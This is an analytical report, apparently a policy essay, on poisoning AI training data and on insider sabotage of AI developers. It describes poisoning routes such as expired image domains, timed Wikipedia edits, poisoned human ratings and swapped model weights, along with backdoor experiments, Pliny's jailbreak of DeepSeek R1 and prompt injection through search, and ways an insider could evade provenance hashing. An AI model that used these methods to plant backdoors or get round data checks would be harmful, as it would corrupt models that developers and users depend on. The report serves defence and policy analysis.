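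A purchased dataset is more likely to end up in the model, because the developer has paid for it. The developer may also check it less closely than text from strangers. However, the seller has a name and a contract, so investigators would know where to start.

Labelling contractors can influence a model with far less data. In the experiments on human ratings, models trained with the most vulnerable tuning method learned harmful behaviour when 0.5% of the ratings were poisoned. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that would be 500, which one person could produce in a week or two. A labelling company can catch a lone dishonest rater by giving several people the same item or by mixing in items whose answers it knows. These checks work less well against a group of raters who coordinate their answers, and such a group could use false identities to get jobs at a company that hires remotely.

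Outsiders may also be able to influence the tuning data. Banerjee and Aarne warn that if a developer trains on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its chatbot, users could reward bad answers until the model gives more of them.

### What $60 could buy in 2023

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on them has to download the pictures. Some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address, under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because people who download the pictures later see something different from what the list's compilers saw.

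The researchers calculated that about $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures. In a test on their own copy, they replaced only 1,000 pictures and trained a model on the result. The model mislabelled a chosen image as intended in 60% of attempts. This attack might have cost more than $60, because the 1,000 pictures needed suitable captions and the researchers had set a budget of $1,000 for the domains.

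The old lists were still in use. The researchers bought some of the expired domains, served no pictures from them and counted the requests. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Wikipedia had a different weakness, because developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes at regular intervals. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a copy is made in those minutes, the false text stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, and into a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. Bans and limits on editing would have stopped anyone long before that, but an attacker would need far fewer false edits.

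### What the dataset keepers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned everyone concerned before they published. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, then added a hash for each picture. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program to compare hashes and discard pictures that do not match.

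This stops the attack but loses a lot of data. Websites often resize and recompress pictures, which changes the hash. One of the six datasets originally listed 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Requiring a match would have discarded more than 60% of the available pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

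Frontier developers can avoid this problem by keeping their own copy of every page, then filtering and training on that copy, but they still depend on whoever controlled the page on the day of the crawl. Carlini and colleagues had no good defense for general web crawls, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with, and legitimate pages change often.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence AI through the open web is probably the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites unrelated to the Russian newspaper of the same name. The sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and they put out 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them. The Decoder cited traffic data putting one site at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

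In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the intended audience was chatbots. It called the practice "LLM grooming", after large language models. Its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, described only a "potential intent". John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, had gone further that January. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", though he had good reason to want to impress them.

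The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit of ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez asked the chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. They reported that the chatbots repeated the story in 33% of answers and debunked it in about 48%, while 18% of answers were inconclusive.

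Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support a falsehood.

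Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics that reputable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic may find little but propaganda. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard, five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned claims that the press had widely debunked. All 34 citations appeared in answers to the first ten questions, which covered obscure topics.

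### Why the two audits disagree

The easier questions can't explain much of the gap. Even if all 21 false answers came from the five NewsGuard questions, which produced 160 answers, the rate would be 13%, far below NewsGuard's 33%.

The second study also left out six of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested, including Claude, Perplexity and Meta AI. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard worded its prompts to get past safety filters, and that it mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They add that NewsGuard published neither its full list of prompts nor its scoring rules, which makes it impossible to tell how much each difference mattered. The companies also had nearly seven weeks between the two tests to correct answers that had drawn bad press. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published a small retest, which its author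 called anecdotal, in which ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected two of NewsGuard's stories as false (UTS 2025).

Neither percentage is an estimate of what ordinary users see, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot about obscure Russian fabrications.

The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for the four chatbots in the second study, whose methods can be inspected. The study's explanation is less certain. Data voids explain the links to Pravda sites well, but only four of the 21 false answers relied on such a link. Nearly all the links came from Copilot, while about two thirds of the false answers came from Gemini. Something else must have caused most of the false answers, perhaps other websites, the models' tendency to make things up, or their training data.

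Alyukov and colleagues also doubt that the network aims at data voids, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a network that republishes everything will fill many voids without aiming at them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, refers to earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such voids on purpose.

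### Search results and training data

Neither audit proves that anyone changed a model's training data. All four chatbots in the Harvard study can search the web, so the false claims may have come from search results rather than from the models' weights. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's later account of their findings, said instead that the content had entered the "training data of major AI chatbots".

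Dates can help show whether a chatbot repeated a story from its training data or found it through search. NewsGuard's stories ran up to February 2025, a month before the audit, and a story published after a model's training data was collected can't have been in that data. Researchers could also ask the same questions with search switched off, or compare models from before and after the network grew. The published rates aren't based on any such comparison.

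Some Pravda text has probably entered training data anyway. A crawler that collects billions of pages would be likely to pick up some of the network's 3.6 million articles a year, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia, which developers often use for training, cited the network's sites. If each article ran to 500 tokens, a year's output would make up about 0.02% of a 10-trillion-token collection. Removing duplicates would cut this considerably because the articles are copies, although translations could remain. The 0.02% share is much larger than the one that planted a backdoor in the experiments with 250 documents, but a false story about the war in Ukraine, unlike a backdoor's trigger, has to compete with a great deal of accurate reporting.

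### The claim about DeepSeek

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny the Liberator's text weakened the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post that Pliny co-wrote and that is based on posts on X from the week before. 0DIN, which pays people who find flaws in AI models and sells security products, published it on its website on 6 February 2025.

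The evidence is R1's response to a single prompt, which instructed it to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. R1 did so without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained it on a public repository where Pliny had collected jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) for more than 25 models. The post's "Confirmation" section cites one of Figueroa's own messages on X.

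R1 may well have learned about Pliny during training, but he is famous among people who follow jailbreaks, so the information could have come from many places besides his repository. The prompt also openly requests an answer that breaks the rules. The post doesn't compare it with the same request under an invented name, so R1 might have complied whatever name was used. The post also doesn't cite any of DeepSeek's training data or a statement from the company.

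Pliny made a similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, and some observers called that data poisoning too. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, he had said that the method worked through the model's search tool, which found text he had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks called it indirect prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that a model reads while it answers.

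It is therefore plausible that Pliny's texts were in R1's training data, but nobody has established that they weakened its safeguards. Nobody has alleged that a state was involved.

### China's warnings

China's Ministry of State Security also warned, on 5 August 2025, that false and biased text in training data threatened the reliability of AI and national security. It said harmful outputs rose by 11.2% when 0.01% of the text was false, according to Zou (2025), *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, in the state newspaper China Daily. The ministry attributed the figures to research that the article does not identify.

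The most likely source of the ministry's figures is the American experiment that put medical misinformation into The Pile. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that a misinformation share of 0.001% in the training data raised harmful answers by 4.8%. The ministry's figures are for ten times as much poisoned data and a little more than twice the effect, so they could come from another run in the same study. This is a guess based on similar numbers. If it is right, the ministry was quoting researchers who had poisoned their own models, and the figures are not evidence that anyone had attacked a Chinese model.

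Zou also quotes Zhang Xi, a professor at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who thinks China is especially vulnerable because good Chinese-language text is scarce. He said Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's large-model datasets, which pushes developers towards machine translations and synthetic text. As an example of a malicious campaign, he said foreign models had produced separatist content about Tibet. But a model trained mostly on foreign text could easily do that without any sabotage. Shen Yang of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that people who manipulate data usually act alone rather than as part of a coordinated plot.

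The warnings continued in December 2025, when the ministry cautioned the public about models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives", according to the China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), which also found official warnings of attacks by "hostile forces". In April 2026, news reports described a hidden trade in poisoning models inside China. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) says that foreign interference made the risks worse, but it is an AI-generated summary of the reports and therefore weak evidence for that claim.

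Both sides worry about political bias as well as sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne fear that American officials could come to rely on a model biased towards the Chinese Communist Party, much as the ministry fears Western bias in the models that Chinese people use.

### Whether any government has done it

There is no public evidence that any government has degraded a frontier model through its training data. The Pravda network has put Russian propaganda into some chatbots' answers, apparently through search, but nobody has shown that it made a model less capable or changed its weights.

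Few people have looked for such attacks in a way that could find them. Carlini and colleagues did so by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and then served different pictures. They found one in the first dataset, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements, and none in the second. Outsiders can't run a search like this on frontier developers' data because it is private. A developer that found planted text might choose not to announce it, and would find it hard to prove who wrote it.

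### Provenance records

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. When a document enters the collection, the developer stores its web address, the date and a hash. Each later step, such as removing duplicates, adds an entry that records the program, the person who ran it and the hash of the result. Just before training, another program recomputes the hashes and stops if one doesn't match.

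With such a record, a developer that learns of a bad source can find and remove everything that came from it, and auditors who suspect a finished model can check what it was trained on. Forethought recommends tamper-proof tracking of all training data, mainly to stop an attacker from inserting unexamined data. But a provenance record covers only a document's history, so even a false article from the Pravda network would have an accurate one.

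Insiders are a harder problem. Suppose a team checks 50,000 tuning examples on Monday and training begins on Friday. On Wednesday, an engineer who can change the files replaces 250 of them. Without a record of what was checked, the model trains on the replacements while everyone believes the whole set is clean. If the system hashed the set on Monday and hashes it again on Friday, the two hashes won't match and the training run stops.

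The comparison fails if the engineer can also change the record, because he can replace Monday's hash with a new one. The developer therefore has to keep the record where people who handle the data cannot edit it. Carlini and colleagues' hashes have the same limitation, since their scheme assumes that whoever maintains a dataset is honest.

The engineer has some options even if he can't alter the record. He could make the change before Monday and hope that the checkers miss it, which is more likely if he knows how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet tuning data less strictly than web text because developers expect attacks from outside. He could also submit the change as a routine update under his own name. The hashes would then match, and the record would expose him only if somebody asked why he had made the update.

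Someone with enough access could skip the training data and replace the finished model with another one. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing and checking the weights at each stage. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier developers did not yet reliably prevent such a swap, and thought that swapping the model would probably be easier than poisoning the data.

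## Whether a state gains by degrading a rival's AI

A foreign intelligence service with an insider at a rival's AI developer can use that person to copy the rival's work, which leaves the rival's AI as good as it was, or to degrade the AI by making it slower, less accurate or less trusted.

### Stealing a capability and damaging it

An engineer who maintains the software that prepares training data might secretly work for another country's intelligence service. If she copies design documents, nobody's work suffers. The service wants the company to do well, because a better model next year means better documents to copy. If she instead slips corrupt data into a training run, she needs the company to do badly, and a company that is doing badly looks for the reason. Baker observed that a spy would prefer the victim never to learn of a theft or a corruption. A spy can often hide theft, but can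 hide sabotage only while the damage is small enough to pass for bad luck.

An agent could rarely both steal and sabotage for long, because an investigation of a failed training run would go through the same access records that show her copying. If copying carried a 1% risk of exposure each month and tampering added a further 20%, she would have a 79% chance of lasting two years by only copying. Doing both would give her about a 25% chance of lasting six months and less than a 0.5% chance of lasting two years. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion would change only if tampering were almost as hard to detect as copying. Military planners use the term "intelligence gain/loss" for the problem of deciding whether an attack is worth losing a source. A service would normally let such an agent steal for as long as possible and order the sabotage, if at all, as her last act.

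A dormant backdoor is an exception because it causes no visible failure. She could plant one and keep copying, but it wouldn't slow the rival down.

Stealing a rival's AI and degrading it both narrow the gap between two countries. But theft leaves two powerful AI projects instead of one, which does not reassure a state that fears any such project could escape human control.

### The case for degradation

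The argument that a state gains by degrading a rival's AI needs four premises:

1. The rival's lead is dangerous.
2. Slowing the rival costs less than speeding up one's own progress.
3. The attacker can hide the act or deny it.
4. The rival's response will be bearable.

The danger of a lead in AI depends largely on whether the lead can suddenly grow. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) could dominate its rivals and perhaps disable their nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will get so far ahead. China was only about six months behind when they wrote, it could probably steal a model it failed to build, and nuclear powers could harden their arsenals. In *Promoting Stability on the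 Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once AI does AI research without human help, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming, and that no government can base its security on the hope that this won't happen.

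Neither side can prove its case in advance, and a government might act on fear alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) therefore recommends that the United States try to reassure its rivals that it would not trample them even if it could.

Sabotaging an AI developer slows only that company, as an attack on its scientists would, and all its competitors benefit. If Russia held back OpenAI, the main winners would probably be Google and DeepSeek. A follower that learns from the leader's papers and models also loses some of its own progress when the leader stalls. Sabotage still looks cheap, since an insider's pay is trivial beside the tens of billions of dollars that a developer spends on data centres. Its defenders can also answer that it makes the victim spend time and money on protection, and that the rest of the industry would have to do the same. That added burden helps a state that has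 given up on catching up more than one that is close behind, because the close follower could usually gain more by stealing.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden can do only limited damage to a model, because tests would reveal a large loss of quality. Banerjee and Aarne add that a state that was caught would suffer diplomatically and might face retaliation. But some sabotage is harder to detect than poisoning a model. Banerjee and Aarne consider it quite plausible that someone would introduce bugs or inefficiencies into the training software, which would delay the work without leaving anything unusual in the finished model. Developers often introduce such bugs by accident. A state can also deny an operation that everyone suspects, especially if the insider was deceived about whom she was working for.

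A state that has its own AI industry and degrades a rival's AI gives the rival both a motive and an excuse to retaliate in kind. The United States, however, has not said how it would respond to such an attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI "a significant gap" and recommends committing in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions. Without such commitments, an attacker can reasonably hope that the response to covert tampering by an insider would be limited to expelling some diplomats and freezing a few bank accounts.

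The premises are also in tension. A lead is most dangerous to rivals shortly before it becomes decisive, but that is presumably also when the leader watches its staff most closely and is readiest to retaliate. Banerjee and Aarne think that states are unlikely to sabotage AI at its present level, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race for human-level AI, and weapons development does not yet depend on it. They expect states to be more tempted if either changes.

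### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In March 2025, the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* turned the case for degradation into a theory of deterrence. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper predicts that great powers will threaten to sabotage any rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, and that because each knows this, none will try to race ahead. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MAIM differs from that doctrine in threatening a first strike on the project itself rather than retaliation after an attack.

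Insiders and covert action are near the bottom of the paper's ladder of escalation. Spies first find out what the rival is building. Well-placed or blackmailed insiders may then tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories, while hackers quietly degrade the training. If that fails, states move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then perhaps to missile strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. To keep this stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell each other what the steps are, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

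A covert insider is an odd way to deter a rival, because a threat works only if the rival notices it. A company whose training run fails because of hidden tampering may blame its own engineers and start again. Hendrycks and Khoja write that early acts of sabotage can signal that a rival has crossed a line, but the victim first has to recognise them as sabotage. They also say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, since the risk of sabotage is enough to discourage racing. That may be true, but a government that can't tell who attacked it doesn't know whose demands to meet.

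Published criticism has concentrated on detection, escalation and redundancy, and Hendrycks and Khoja's essay answers much of it.

A state has to know when its rival is close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns of two errors. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence and order an attack. Or they might count chips and data centres correctly but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in a similar way in January 2025. Spying would reduce these errors, but an agent who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal the research too, and the rival can't tell which the agent came to do.

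The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, makes a related point in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks has proposed treating thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI argues that AI takes over research gradually, so no single day's progress justifies an attack. MIRI also considers the proposal for inspections circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

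Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme. They say that in most projections the step from automated research to superintelligence takes months or years, which leaves time to act. They also say deterrence can work without exact red lines. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response, they point out, and nobody has taken the grid down. This is weak evidence that deterrence works, since a rival with no wish to start a war would have left the grid alone anyway.

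The critics worry even more about escalation. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and suggest that China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also says it is hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But it notes that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Mazarr says neither side could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

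These objections apply far more to missile strikes than to the use of insiders. If the threat of missile strikes isn't credible, states that want to interfere are left with covert methods, which may not keep working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers become very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence of this kind would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead wants AI facilities hidden, dispersed and duplicated so that nobody gains by attacking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. This advice fits better with what companies will do anyway, since no developer is likely to leave itself open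 to foreign agents for the sake of strategic stability.

The redundancy objection is that sabotage only delays a rival's project. MIRI notes that developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can go back to the last good one. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on more slowly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, ask why the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that stops its project gives up about as much as one that loses it to an attack, so it might as well try.

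Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful even if the rival races on, because the rival has to divert resources into protecting itself, and if it refuses all talks, other states learn how hostile it is. They hope states can hold off superintelligence for some years, until they can reach a verifiable agreement. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the one implied by the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

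MIRI's point about saved copies is strongest for crude interference. A developer that saves its model every few hours and notices the damage after ten days loses about ten days. If the training data was poisoned from the beginning, none of the saved copies is clean, and the developer may have to start again. An insider who handles data can therefore cause a longer delay than one who can only crash the computers.

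### Sabotage that has happened

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites attacks on the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents for states sabotaging each other's AI.

The Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear program is undisputed. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the equipment that made heavy water, a material for nuclear reactors, at the Vemork plant in occupied Norway. A scientist who had helped design the plant gave the raid's planners its layout. The plant was producing again within months, and the Allies bombed it that November. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining stock home in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry, killing 14 Norwegian civilians. But Germany was far from having a bomb, so even complete success may have changed little.

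Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's underground plant in Natanz. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings. The attack is well established because researchers found the worm in 2010 and analyzed its code, and Iran's president admitted that year that software had caused trouble with some centrifuges. Responsibility is less certain, since journalists have attributed the attack to the United States and Israel on the word of unnamed officials, and neither government has officially confirmed it. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so somebody probably had to carry the worm, or something infected with it, inside. Press accounts say a man recruited by Dutch intelligence did this, but disagree about who he was.

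Stuxnet's effect was limited. Iran replaced roughly 1,000 centrifuges, and MIRI estimates that the worm affected about 11% of those it could have reached. Iran's total output of enriched uranium still rose in 2010, although it might have risen faster without the attack. Hackers linked to Iran later attacked American banks and wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Many American officials saw these attacks as partly retaliation. The argument for degrading a rival's AI requires that the response be bearable. Iran's was, but Iran was much weaker than the countries it blamed, and China or the United States could do much more damage.

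In 2015 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the operation, that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear programme but failed because it could not reach the machines that ran it. An AI developer with thousands of employees, suppliers and visitors offers an attacker many more ways in than an isolated country with few foreign contractors.

The story of faulty software passed to the Soviet Union is only partly established. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave the French, who code-named him Farewell, thousands of documents about Soviet theft of Western technology. Gus Weiss, an official on the US National Security Council, later wrote in a CIA journal that the Americans had used lists from these documents to let the Soviets steal doctored goods. He mentioned flawed chips in military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline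 and defective plans for chemical plants. Weiss was in a position to know, but he was also describing his own success.

In 2004 Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, made the famous claim that doctored control software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. A former KGB officer from the region denied it, saying that the only explosion there that year was smaller and had an ordinary cause. Weiss's account doesn't mention an explosion, and no confirming record from the time appears to have become public. The explosion is therefore doubtful, though it is credible that goods were doctored.

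If Weiss is right, the Soviet thieves delivered the sabotage themselves. An AI developer that discovers a spy could in principle use the same method by leaving false training recipes for the spy to steal, which would waste months of a rival's computing time. Every theft carries this risk, which somewhat weakens the general case for stealing over sabotage.

### Doubt as the damage

An attacker can also make people stop using an AI system that works, which Drake calls "confidence erosion". He argues that any ethical organisation will pause a system if it makes an obvious error that looks like the result of tampering, and that an adversary gains by casting doubt even on a sound programme. Drake also thinks hostile services might wait to act until users trust a system completely. People tend to be too optimistic about answers from technology, so by then they have stopped checking.

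In a scenario from Banerjee and Aarne's report, a developer learns that the coding agent it released nine months earlier has been deliberately poisoned. By then the agent has written nearly all new American software, and nobody can tell the safe code from the rest, so companies and agencies have to rewrite years of work. The flaws were few enough to pass for ordinary mistakes, but the rewriting is expensive because it covers all the good code as well.

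This is fiction, but governments have dropped products without proof of wrongdoing. In 2017 the United States ordered its agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, and in 2024 it banned new US sales. Officials said the Russian government could force the company to misuse its access to customers' computers. They published no proof that Kaspersky had planted anything, and the company denied any wrongdoing.

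An attacker might then claim to have poisoned a model without doing so. Whether this persuades a user to suspend the model depends on what the user stands to lose. Suppose a defence ministry gets $10 million of benefit a month from a model and would lose $1 billion if it had a harmful backdoor. The ministry should suspend the model for a month to investigate if it thinks the chance of that loss during the month is above 1%, so it could be right to stop because of a claim it considers almost certainly false. A marketing firm that gets $10,000 of benefit a month and risks losing $20,000 should keep using the model unless it thinks the chance is above 50%.

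But such claims are easy to make, so people soon discount them, as they do hoax bomb threats. Pliny the Liberator's poorly supported claim about DeepSeek's R1 is the closest to a real test, and there is no sign that many users gave up R1 because of it. Governments that restricted DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025 were willing to act on suspicion, but they mostly cited data protection and security rather than claims of this kind.

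An unsupported claim of poisoning from an unknown person would probably have little effect except on the most cautious organisations. A government that made the claim openly would be more credible but would lose its deniability. An attacker would be more dangerous if it revealed one working backdoor and said there were many others, even if there were none. Confirming the first backdoor would make the rest of the claim believable, and the developer would have no practical way to rule out the others because testers can't try every possible trigger.

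A state can also benefit if a rival doubts its own staff or work. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that Stuxnet's designers had wanted the Iranians to think the failures were their own fault. An AI developer that suspects its staff might dismiss good engineers, restrict access to its data and repeat finished work, so even a false rumour of infiltration could slow it down.

### Poison that comes back

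Anyone's crawler can collect a public web page. If a Chinese intelligence service planted text on English-language sites for American developers to find, Chinese developers would probably collect some of it too. They may be especially exposed because good Chinese text is scarce.

The attacking intelligence service knows which pages it has poisoned and could give its own country's developers a list of them to avoid. But engineers at several private companies would then have the list, and some of them will change jobs or emigrate. A leaked list would prove who was behind the attack. If the service kept the list to itself, the country's own models would be poisoned too.

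Data that teaches false claims or lowers a model's general quality harms any model trained on it. A dormant backdoor seems safer for the attacker, but anyone who discovers the trigger in an American model can try it on Chinese ones. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so an investigator can test their models without permission. Stuxnet had a similar problem. It spread far beyond Natanz, to perhaps 100,000 computers, and did almost no damage elsewhere because it acted only on the equipment it was built for, but the spread allowed outside researchers to find and analyse it.

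An insider who poisons a rival's private tuning data keeps the poison off the public web, but it could still reach the attacking state's own models through distillation if its developers train on the rival model's answers. A backdoor probably wouldn't survive distillation, since ordinary answers don't contain its trigger. A bias that affects every answer would carry over more easily.

China has a large AI industry and learns a good deal from American models, so it has some reason not to poison material that both countries use. North Korea has less reason to hold back, because it has much less AI of its own to damage.

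## Protective measures and what they cost

An AI developer cannot count on fear of retaliation to deter governments, though it may deter some. The developer can investigate people before trusting them, limit what each of them sees, require a second person's approval for dangerous actions, look for unusual access and make it easy for staff to report suspicious approaches. Each measure slows research or intrudes on staff, nearly all of whom are honest. If applied badly, these measures may also drive away the people a country most wants to keep.

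### RAND's security levels

Most current proposals build on *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. It defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a company should be able to stop. Level 2 does not include protection against insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. RAND thought level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

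The 2024 levels cover only the theft of model weights, which are too large for anyone to memorise. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended them to know-how, some of which an engineer can give away in a short conversation. The table combines personnel measures from both reports. Each level also requires the measures from the levels below it.

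| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some personnel measures that first appear there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training, access to sensitive files by job |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Informal limits on sharing, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Screening of new staff, formal compartments, automated monitoring |
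| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Two-person access to the most sensitive know-how, reporting of relationships, approval of foreign travel |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-cleared staff, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

The security levels are based on expert judgement rather than measured results, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. In 2024, some insisted that a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. The experts consulted for the 2026 report agreed that the strictest measures are expensive and that weaker ones would not stop a determined state. They disagreed about whether protecting a given company's know-how is worth the disruption.

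### Vetting

Personnel vetting means checking a person's identity, history and ties before and during their access to sensitive work. An ordinary company checks criminal records and previous jobs. An American security clearance investigation also covers debts, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, according to *AI Security Priorities*. Investigators look for lies and for anything a foreign service could use as leverage. Applicants can be prosecuted for lying on the government's forms, while someone who lies to a private employer usually loses only the job.

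Vetting works best against people who already have something to hide and much less well against those who turn later, as most known insiders did. Google hired Linwei Ding three years before he began copying its files. Kevin Mallory and Stewart Nozette had held high clearances, and the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while he was spying for Moscow. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends repeating the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes.

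The paper describes two ways to extend government vetting to AI companies. The government could run the full clearance process for researchers in sensitive jobs, or only selected checks, such as for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The narrower version seems better for most AI staff. It still uses information that only a government has, but it spares people an inquiry into their medical history. It also creates a smaller file for hackers to steal, a risk shown by the theft of clearance records from the Office of Personnel Management.

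Specialists see vetting as useful but not urgent. *AI Security Priorities* ranks enhanced government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness among possible improvements to AI security, and does not place them in the top ten for importance. Only 14 people attended the scoring workshop, so the exact rank means little. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, but vetting is not among the recommendations the paper lists as matching the company's business.

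### An illustration of screening

As with a filter for poisoned documents, even an accurate check on staff produces mostly false alarms when agents are rare. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, five of whom secretly work for a foreign state, and a check catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of honest people. The check would flag about four agents and 100 honest people.

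| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Honest staff | About 100 | About 4,895 | 4,995 |

About 96% of the people flagged are innocent. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose 25 honest employees for each agent it removed, and it would still employ one agent, who would now have a clean record. The number of people flagged is also little help in judging whether the company has any agents, because it would flag about 104 people if it had five agents and about 100 if it had none.

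Repeating the check flags more honest people. If the errors were independent from year to year, an annual check would flag about 480 of them at least once over five years.

A second, different check on the 104 people would help. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about three agents and two honest people would fail both. But the company would then miss two of its five agents. The mistakes would also probably be related. If the first investigator flags someone for having relatives in China, the second is likely to worry about that person for the same reason.

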